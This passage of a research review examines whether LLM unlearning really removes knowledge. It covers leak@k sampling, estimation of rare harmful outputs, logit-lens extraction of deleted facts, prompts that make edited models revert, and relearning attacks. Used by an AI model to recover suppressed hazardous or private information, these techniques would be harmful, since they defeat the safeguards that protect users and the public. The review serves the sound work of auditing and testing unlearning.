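| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | Retained questions |
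|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| Never-taught | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

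The never-taught model "leaks" 62 per cent of the answers within 128 samples, although it never saw them. These must be correct guesses or wrong answers that the scoring model accepted. Many TOFU questions are about things like a genre or a profession, which have a limited number of plausible answers, and this model had learned what such answers look like from the other 180 authors. The same thing happens on MUSE, where a never-taught model was asked which number will replace bus route 666 and produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

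A raw leak@k score therefore does not measure retained knowledge. NPO scores 0.745, but this is only 0.123 above what guessing achieves. The original model scores 0.264 above guessing, so by this measure NPO removed about half of the original model's advantage. This estimate is rough, because a model can know an answer and still produce it no more often than a guesser would.

A score far below 0.622 also differs from that of a model that never learned the material. A never-taught model is sometimes right by luck, so a model that is almost never right must be avoiding either the correct answer or the question. If it avoids only the correct answer, the absence is informative. Suppose a never-taught model names historical fiction as an author's genre in 10 per cent of samples. Fifty samples without it would occur by chance only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a tester who knew the normal rate could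 infer that training had targeted historical fiction. If the model gives vague replies to every question about that author, the tester learns only that the author was a target. Leak@k gives a low score in both cases, so aiming for the lowest possible leakage, as Reisizadeh and colleagues prefer, is different from aiming to imitate a never-taught model. The difference also appears in tests that compare log-probabilities directly.

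Guessing is an even bigger problem for multiple-choice questions. Picking at random among four options gives a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so leak@k on WMDP's options mostly measures how much a model varies its choices. The RMU model's accuracy rose with *k*, while the NPO model's stayed at 26 per cent for every *k*. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94 per cent of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. The RMU model's free-form answers are better evidence, since they revealed more as the number of samples grew, at least at a temperature and top-p of 1. But there is no version of Zephyr-7B that was never taught the material, so we can't tell how much of this increase is ordinary guessing.

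### Training on the leaked answers

The entropy penalty performed poorly in this comparison, with a leak@128 of 0.764 against 0.745 for NPO alone. This may be partly because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the penalised model with a tenth of the learning rate that Scholten and colleagues had used, and added a standard training loss. The penalty also has an inherent weakness, because it favours a peaked distribution regardless of which answer is at the peak. If that answer paraphrases the forbidden one, the penalty makes the model leak it more reliably.

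Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a remedy that targets the leaked answers. It starts from a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. In each round on TOFU, the current model answers every forget-set question 20 times, and an automatic scorer picks out the responses that imply the true answer. RULE adds these to the forget set and trains for five more epochs. It also samples five answers to each retain-set question and adds the correct ones to the retain set. If lowering the probability of one sentence raises that of a paraphrase, the paraphrase becomes a target in the next round. The whole process takes about two hours with three rounds.

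RULE's leak@128 of 0.041 on TOFU probably makes it look more effective than it is. It was trained on the test questions, and the same kind of scorer both selected the training examples and graded the results. For MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated training questions that did not overlap with the test. Starting from a BLUR-NPO model, RULE reduced leak@128 only from 0.79 to 0.68. Leak@1 rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15, and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20. Most likely, RULE works best on the questions it was trained on.

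In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report that a newer method, PARS, cuts leak@64 on TOFU by 82.7 per cent. But they also prove that a model whose output leaks nothing can still encode the answer in its hidden states.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Leakage on TOFU is very uneven across questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206 per sample, 32 samples would expose 99.9 per cent of the answers, but the measured figure is 63 per cent. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the growth with a power law:

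$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

For NPO, γ is 0.223. If the curve continued unchanged, which nobody has tested, reaching 95 per cent would take roughly 240,000 samples per question. Measuring the information that far into the tail requires a method other than plain sampling.

Harmful requests show the same long tail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, with no attempt to disguise the requests. They counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer:

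| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63 per cent of the requests as having produced a harmful answer. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B show that it made such errors less often on their answers, but some of the rarest answers it flagged may still be harmless.

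To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely it is under the real model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered copy gives one once in five. Of 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 0.0001. The same number of samples from the real model would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful answer.

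The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights. Checking its estimates against ordinary sampling also becomes unreliable for the rarest answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. The estimates also depend heavily on wording, and an ordinary paraphrase raised the 5-in-a-trillion estimate to 0.0015.

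Angell and colleagues did not test unlearned models, but a developer could probably adapt their method by using the model from before unlearning as the altered copy, since it readily gives the forgotten answers. To interpret the result, the developer would still need a model that was never taught those answers.

### Forecasting across many queries

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst of a million different queries is to draw out some content, after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous queries in a small test set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of the unwanted output that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large *n* this follows a straight line:

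$$\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = A - b\ln n$$

Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these two points, the negative logarithm of the probability falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which means it is multiplied by about two-thirds. If we apply the same factor twice more, we forecast that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 0.002 and one in 100,000 has a probability above 0.017. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

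Researchers tested a forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

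In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the log-probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of conveying the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts remained accurate. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries, so they don't cover a user who adapts after each failure.

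Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a given token ranks first under greedy decoding when the input varies at random. This is easy to confuse with the chance of a leak, but a token that ranks second for every input would have a probability of zero by this definition, even if sampling would produce it often. Their results are therefore more useful as a test of estimation methods than as evidence about suppressed answers.

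The study used models of one, two and four layers, small enough to establish the true probabilities with about four billion random inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did best. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. QLD splits each recorded hidden vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns *n* observations into *n*² artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The study covered only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently chosen tokens.

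Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that part of this ranking depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, but a real auditor would not have those probabilities. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned exactly zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

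Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps of one in ten. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but more scattered, and some were far too low because the method assumed the wrong shape for the tails of the model's activations. Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD may be better for an auditor who is most worried about missing a failure, since its errors tend to be overestimates.

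## Reading suppressed answers from intermediate layers

Sampling measures only what reaches the output. Most current language models are transformers, which build their predictions over dozens of layers, and an answer that the last layers suppress may still be prominent in the middle layers. Researchers look for such answers in the hidden states between layers. This requires access to the model's weights, or at least its hidden states, so the results are about what a model encodes, not what an API user could see.

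### The logit lens

At each token position, a transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix) to get the logits. The logit lens applies these two steps to the vector from an earlier layer ℓ and skips the layers in between:

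$$u_i^{(\ell)} = w_i^\top\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and sorting these gives each token's rank. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that reading out an intermediate vector this way amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. It can work because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, so an early vector is already part of the final one. In GPT-2, the readouts move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

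The table shows invented readouts from a four-layer model after unlearning. The model's output matches the five-city example after the penalty, but here the suppression happens inside the network.

| Token | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| London | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
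| Cairo | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Oslo | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Paris is in last place at the output but in first place after layer 2.

Real readouts are often less clear, especially in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token. One cause is that the skipped updates are not zero on average, so leaving them out distorts the result. Another is that layers can represent the same feature differently, but the output matrix fits only the last layer's format.

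The lens is also biased toward some tokens regardless of the prompt. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities diverged from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits. A token may therefore rank high in a middle layer because of this bias rather than the prompt.

### Lenses with trained parts

The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, corrects these distortions with a learned matrix *A* and a learned offset *b* for each layer:

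$$u_i^{(\ell)} = w_i^\top\, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The resulting predictions are more accurate and much less biased. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's output rather than the correct answers doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned.

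Unlearning changes a model's output, and a lens trained on the unlearned model learns to reproduce that output, possibly including the suppression. A tester could train the lens on the original model and apply it to the unlearned one. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. But a transferred lens approximates the original model's later layers, so an answer it recovers may be what the original model would have produced from that intermediate vector.

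*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses a third readout, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the skipped layers with a linear approximation. This approximation is the average, over a corpus, of how small changes in an intermediate vector affect a later one. The paper uses this lens because unlearning may alter the geometry of the residual stream without removing the association, in which case the plain logit lens would miss it.

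*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to check unlearning applied at different depths. After unlearning at layer 30, the lens recovered the forget set about as well as before. After unlearning at layers 9 and 16, recall fell to 1.5 per cent in English and 1.2 per cent in Hindi, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is gone from the internal representations.

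In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the logit lens largely failed to surface forgotten knowledge in models unlearned with methods that, like RMU, disrupt activations, but fine-tuning on a few samples related to the forget set brought it back. Fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology samples could hardly have taught, so the models must still have encoded it. A clear answer in a middle layer is therefore better evidence that knowledge was suppressed than a blank reading is that it was removed.

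### Recovering edited facts from candidate lists

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) made the best-known use of the lens to recover deleted facts, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They deleted one fact at a time, using either ROME, which changed one layer, or MEMIT, which spread the change over three. The facts, 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, all had single-token answers that GPT-J knew. The standard edit made the model reply "dummy".

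They counted an extraction as successful if the deleted answer appeared anywhere in a list of *B* candidates, with *B* usually set to 20. Their reasoning was that someone guessing a password often gets several attempts, and that a phone number isn't private if it appears on a list of ten. They built the lists in three ways:

- Head projection takes the *k* most likely tokens from the logit lens at each of several layers. In the four-layer example, the top tokens after layers 2 and 3 are Paris and London, so two candidates are enough.
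- Probability delta takes the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next. Paris gains 0.25 between layers 1 and 2 and loses 0.33 between layers 2 and 3, the largest change in each case.
- Rephrasing samples the model's ordinary answers to automatic paraphrases of the question. It needs only text access.

The two lens methods recovered up to 38 per cent of the answers deleted by the standard ROME edit on CounterFact, and rephrasing recovered 29 per cent. Probability delta reached 18 per cent with a single candidate. Extending the list beyond 20 candidates barely helped.

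The table gives success rates with 20 candidates for each way of deleting the fact, using ROME on CounterFact:

| Aim of the edit | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Lower the answer's probability | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Insert a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Keep the answer out of each layer's top *k* | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
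| Flatten each layer's readout | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| Lower the answer's probability for paraphrases too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

Inserting a false answer left the true one on the list almost every time, although on zsRE head projection recovered it in only 21 per cent of cases. Maximising the entropy of the readout at several layers was the best defence against the lens. The old answer then usually dropped out of the top tokens, whereas it kept a tiny lead in the simplified calculation for a flattening objective.

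None of these defences protected much against rephrasing. Adding paraphrases to the edit protected against those paraphrases but not against new ones. A more aggressive edit reduced the leaks but cut accuracy on related facts by 28 percentage points.

MEMIT suppressed answers less well than ROME. With the "dummy" edit, head projection recovered 89 per cent of the zsRE answers, the highest rate that Patil and colleagues emphasise. Even with the flattening defence, 34 per cent of the CounterFact answers remained recoverable. MEMIT's edits were also less complete, which may explain part of the gap.

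As with leak@k, some of these hits may be lucky guesses, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that was never taught the answers, which would show how many. Patil and colleagues also chose the layers and the value of *k* that made extraction most successful. The low rates under the flattening defence show that extraction doesn't always succeed, but a flattened readout also contains fewer plausible guesses, so those rates can't serve as a baseline for guessing.

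### Old answers inside edited models

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of an edited model bring back the old answer. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when suitable text comes before the question. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. After the edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but reverts to the old one if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

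When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the model reverted to that answer in 55 per cent of test cases after ROME and in 73 per cent after AlphaEdit, a newer method. These figures are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted.

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output separately and found that the feed-forward blocks tended to make the old answer less likely, while certain attention heads in later layers made it more likely. They then switched off every head whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent.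 In Llama edited with ROME, this cut the old answer's final probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent.

They also split each head's output matrix into separate directions. In one late head, the most important 5 per cent of directions had the old answer among their top five tokens in 63 per cent of cases, and the new answer in 2 per cent. Similar heads were active in unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the top 10 per cent of directions there lowered the forgotten answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent.

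Switching components off is stronger evidence than a readout alone because it shows that the model uses what the lens picks up, but it does not show where the answer comes from. All three kinds of introduction in the editing tests contain the old answer, and attention heads can copy a name from the prompt, so a model that had never learned who the president was might still say "Joe Biden" after reading a summary of his life.

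### Unlearning methods built on the lens

Some unlearning methods use the lens to decide what to change. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, edit a token's rank directly. Their method works on columns of weights in the feed-forward blocks, which they call neurons. It first finds layers that rank the unwanted token highly, then picks neurons that are strongly active for the prompt and also promote that token. For each such neuron *n*, it takes these steps:

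1. Multiply *n* by the output matrix *U*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Lower the unwanted token's score and leave the others alone.
3. Convert the new scores *v* back into a neuron:

$$n_{\text{new}} = U^{+} v$$

Here *U*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. The conversion is inexact because a neuron has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the method repeats the steps until the token reaches the intended rank. For Llama-3-8B, the intended rank was about 105,000 out of 128,256 within each neuron. In the layer's readout, it was about 750, which keeps the token away from the top and bottom of the list, where a tester might look. The method targets only the two rarest tokens of each secret, since an attacker needs the whole sequence.

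Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on email addresses and web links that Llama-3-8B had memorised, and on invented social security numbers that they had taught it. Their score is the token's rank, capped at 100. They score a secret by the better hidden of its two tokens, in the layer where the secret is most exposed. On the logit-lens test, REVS scored 99 for social security numbers, 78 for links and 60 for email addresses. The flattening defence from Patil and colleagues did better on email addresses, with 70. With an average of 60, many addresses could still have tokens near the top in some layer.

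The side effects were also uneven. After the edit, the model still reproduced 82 per cent of the social security numbers it was meant to keep, but only 31 per cent of the links. A second test, which picks out the tokens whose scores change most between layers, is uninformative because even the unedited model scored above 90. A more basic limitation is that REVS changes a token's rank in the same kind of projection that the main test uses. Probes might find the information in another form, but Ashuach and colleagues leave those tests to future work.

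Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the lens in *TULIP* to choose which layers to change. They began with an experiment on TOFU using two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all the authors and one never-taught copy. They ran both on the same forget-set question, replaced the never-taught copy's hidden vector at one layer with the other copy's vector, and let the remaining layers run. Given the preceding tokens of the answer, the never-taught copy predicted 61 per cent of the next tokens correctly on its own and all of them with the transplanted vector.

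A transplant near the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed because little computation remains, so how early the transplant begins to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues call the layer from which it always succeeds the boundary between forming an answer and reading it out, and they found that the depth of this boundary varied widely between inputs. An unlearning method that acts on one fixed layer will therefore act too early for some answers and too late for others.

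A developer usually has no never-taught copy, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens. For each input, it takes the earliest layer from which the answer's token stays at rank 1. It then trains the layers up to that point to minimise

$$\cos^2\!\big(\text{norm}(h_\ell),\, w_y\big)$$

where *w_y* is the answer's row in the output matrix. The minimum is at a right angle, where the lens gives the token a logit of exactly zero. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss doesn't reward pushing the token ever further down. A second term keeps the hidden vectors for retained text close to their original values.

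Kim and colleagues also compared three lenses by how well the answer's logit separated layers before the true boundary from those after it. The plain logit lens had a higher AUROC than the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens. Kim and colleagues suspect that training lets the other two predict the answer before the model itself has finished forming it. Such early predictions make the boundary harder to locate, but they might help a tester who only wants to find traces of the answer.

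The forgetting score on TOFU is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the material to be forgotten, so a high score means the test found no clear difference. With 5 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors to be forgotten, TULIP scored 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B. LUNAR, which steers activations towards those of a refusal, scored 0.54, NPO 0.24 and RMU 0.14. On Llama-3.2-3B with 10 per cent to be forgotten, however, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR 0.37. On WMDP, TULIP cut accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43 to 27 per cent, close to chance, but accuracy on biology questions, initially 65 per cent, fell only to 37 per cent.

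The effect largely survived paraphrasing the questions (a score of 0.81) and rounding the weights to 8 bits (0.92). Rounding to 4 bits reduced the score to 0.30. Kim and colleagues suggest that the change is too localised to survive such coarse rounding. But the same rounding raised RMU's score from 0.14 to 0.35, so rounding can move the score in either direction, and a lower score alone does not prove that the old answers came back. Neither paraphrasing nor rounding tests whether brief fine-tuning would restore them.

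### Measures that do not use the vocabulary

A tester can also examine hidden states without translating them into tokens. This avoids the distortions a lens introduces, but it doesn't identify a specific answer. At most, it can indicate that the model still represents a topic as familiar.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure what they call activation fragmentation. They take a question about, say, Harry Potter, replace the identifying name, and subtract the hidden vector for the anonymised version from the vector for the original. What remains should be the part due to the concept. If the model knows the concept, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter. One version of the measure averages the differences within batches of questions, scales each average to length 1 and computes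 the mean squared distance between them:

$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

Here *c̄* is the average cosine similarity between batches. Identical directions give a *D* of 0, and unrelated ones give 2.

In all ten models, *D* was lower for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, by 1.2 on average. Some of this gap may be unrelated to knowledge. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while TOFU's questions are about separate people, so the differences for TOFU might scatter more anyway.

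The more relevant experiment applied five unlearning methods to three models and three topics, then tried to recover the knowledge. Across 44 or 45 runs, the rank correlations with successful recovery were moderate:

- For recovery with examples in the prompt, the correlation with *D* was −0.51, so more scattered differences went with less recovery.
- For recovery with an automatically optimised string of text, the best predictors used the raw hidden vectors, with correlations of −0.51 for their similarity and +0.45 for their spread.
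- For recovery by steering the activations, the correlation with the spread of the differences was +0.48, so more scatter went with more recovery.

Scatter is hard to use as a general safety score because the correlation changes sign, so a model that looks safer against one method may look more exposed to another. Peleg and colleagues propose that prompting needs one coherent direction while the other two methods benefit from many, but they did not test this explanation. The first correlation is also weakly supported, because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model. Peleg and colleagues report stronger correlations of −0.85 and −0.89 at individual layers, but these come from only 11 and 15 runs and are the strongest found in a search over many layers and measures.

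Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what the hidden states reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. Let *Y* be that yes-or-no label, *B* the hidden state before unlearning and *U* the one after. The information that each state carries about *Y* splits into a shared part and a part unique to that state:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{only }B}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{only }U}$$

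They call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on each model's last hidden layer to predict *Y*, and add a penalty when the two classifiers disagree. If half the texts belong to the forget set, the label carries 1 bit of information. If the classifiers leave an average of 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the label, the estimated residual knowledge is 0.41 bits.

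That figure is for gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with TOFU. NPO left 0.26 bits and RMU 0.08. A model retrained without the forget set left 0.002 bits, which is good evidence that the classifiers were not just detecting differences in style between the two sets of text.

Residual knowledge also predicted how well two known methods reversed the unlearning. Across three model families, it correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of brief fine-tuning, and at 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of removing a refusal direction from the activations. A standard test for training data that uses output probabilities had weaker correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively.

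The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a clear warning, but a low value is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU may have scored 0.08 bits because it scrambled the hidden states beyond what a simple classifier can decode, and the fine-tuning results in *Beyond Forgetting* suggest that scrambled knowledge can come back. The label is also a limitation, because a model that recognises that a question concerns a forgotten author could score high on residual knowledge without encoding the answer.

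The audit requires hidden states from both the original and the unlearned model, which an outside tester rarely has. Goel and colleagues suggest that a version for closed models could work from logits or log-probabilities alone, but their experiments use only hidden states.

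## Comparing answer probabilities with a model that never learned the answer

Testers use probes, lenses and relearning tests to tell whether knowledge has been removed from a model or only suppressed, but usually nobody knows which is true of the models they test. Kaleem therefore tried these tests on small models built to retain certain facts and on models that had never learned them. The experiments also produced a simpler test that needs only the probability of the forgotten answer.

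### Models with known contents

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12, including Paris, Cairo and Oslo. The study used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million. Every city is a single token in both models, so the probability of that token is the probability of the whole answer. The models learned the birth cities of 108 people, then had to forget the cities of 48 and keep those of the other 60. No model learned about the remaining 48 people, who formed the control group.

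The comparison uses three kinds of model:

- The present model learned all 108 facts and never went through unlearning.
- The absent model is a never-taught model. It started from the same base model and trained for the same number of passes, but only on the 60 people to keep. Kaleem trained three of these with different random seeds, to see how much they differ by chance.
- The suppressed models learned everything and then went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. On GPT-2, only the last layer or the last three of 12 could change. On Qwen3, only the last layer or the last seven of 28 could change.

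Freezing the lower layers guarantees that the facts remain in the suppressed model. For any prompt, these layers produce the same hidden vector as they do in the original model. The original model's upper layers turn that vector into the right city, so the vector must contain the fact. A test that cannot distinguish the suppressed model from one that never learned the facts therefore cannot show that the facts have been removed.

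Longer unlearning makes a model forget more but also damages it more, so Kaleem compared models at a matched operating point. This was the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions:

- The model gave the right city for at most 15 per cent of the forgotten people.
- It kept at least 80 per cent of the present model's accuracy on the retained people.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the present model's.

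The suppressed models met these conditions easily, but the ordinary unlearning methods often did not. Gradient difference failed on both models. RMU succeeded only on Qwen3, where it needed a longer run and barely stayed within the limits. NPO succeeded with two of three seeds on GPT-2. On Qwen3, two of its three seeds passed only under a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem set after the first attempt. The conclusions about ordinary unlearning methods therefore rest on very few models.

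### Tests that detect suppressed facts

Each test scores every forgotten person, and the AUROC compares these scores with those from a never-taught model. Behaviour did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught one, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for questions worded as in training and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases. On GPT-2, comparing never-taught models with each other gave values between 0.44 and 0.56, so most of these results are within chance variation.

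Tests with more access did separate them. The table gives the AUROC against the never-taught model, where values far from 0.5 in either direction indicate a difference:

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
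| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe predicts a person's city from the hidden vector, and Kaleem scored it only on people left out of its training. For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people, measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, and compared that gain with the gain from fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about. One invented person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so an extra gain on the half left out of fine-tuning suggests the model still encoded those facts.

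The tests disagree most clearly about RMU. A probe finds no more trace of the facts in the RMU model than in a model that was never taught them, yet the RMU model relearns them at least as readily as models known to contain them. Kaleem suggests that it relearns quickly because its weights are still close to those of the model that has the facts, even though a linear classifier can no longer detect the facts in its hidden vectors. So although probes can detect suppressed facts, a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the facts were removed.

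For NPO, the disagreement is less certain than Kaleem's summary implies. On Qwen3, the probe's last-layer AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62 counts as the never-taught level, while the relearning test's 0.58 to 0.61 counts as much faster relearning. The contrast comes from a second scale, where 0 is the never-taught model's average and 1 is the present model's. NPO scores at most 0.11 on this scale for the probe but 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. The scale is probably unreliable for relearning, because the present model already knows nearly all the answers and has little left to gain. RMU scores 3.2 on it, well above the present model's 1. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so we don't know how much the result varies by chance.

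On Qwen3, the lens shows that NPO pushed the right city's probability below its level in the never-taught model, both in the middle layers and at the output. RMU left a partial trace of the city in the middle layers.

Kaleem also used the known cases to reject a test from an earlier, unpublished version of the study. Under that test, a change counted as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for the forgotten people as for the control group. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a concept, failed the test in every layer of GPT-2, with ratios between 1.08 and 1.40. A suppressed Qwen3 model passed with a ratio of 1.60, although 27 of its 28 layers were unchanged.

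### Forgotten answers below the never-taught level

The test in the bottom row of the table needs no access to weights or hidden states, and it was the only one that flagged every unlearned model. On GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, while the unlearned models averaged between −28 and −46. On Qwen3, the never-taught average was −11.4 nats and the suppressed models averaged about −70. An AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17 means a forgotten answer usually scored lower in the unlearned model than in the never-taught one.

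The never-taught models gave the correct city a log-probability below −2.5 nats, which is what each of the 12 cities would get if a model divided its probability evenly among them. The never-taught models had learned from examples about 60 other people to name one city with confidence, so they were probably confident in the wrong city. The baseline should therefore be measured on a never-taught model rather than calculated from an even split.

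Some of the drop has nothing to do with the forgotten people. Kaleem separated this part using the control group, whose cities no model had learned. If unlearning also makes their cities less likely, that is general damage. Only the additional drop for the forgotten people is specific to them. The table shows the differences from the never-taught model in nats:

| Model | General damage | Specific to the forgotten people | Total |
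|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, last layer trained | −14.1 | −22.7 | −36.8 |
| GPT-2, suppressed, last three layers trained | −10.0 | −8.6 | −18.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO, first seed | −15.9 | −7.8 | −23.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO, second seed | −16.8 | −9.7 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3, NPO, three seeds | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 | −23.2 to −46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

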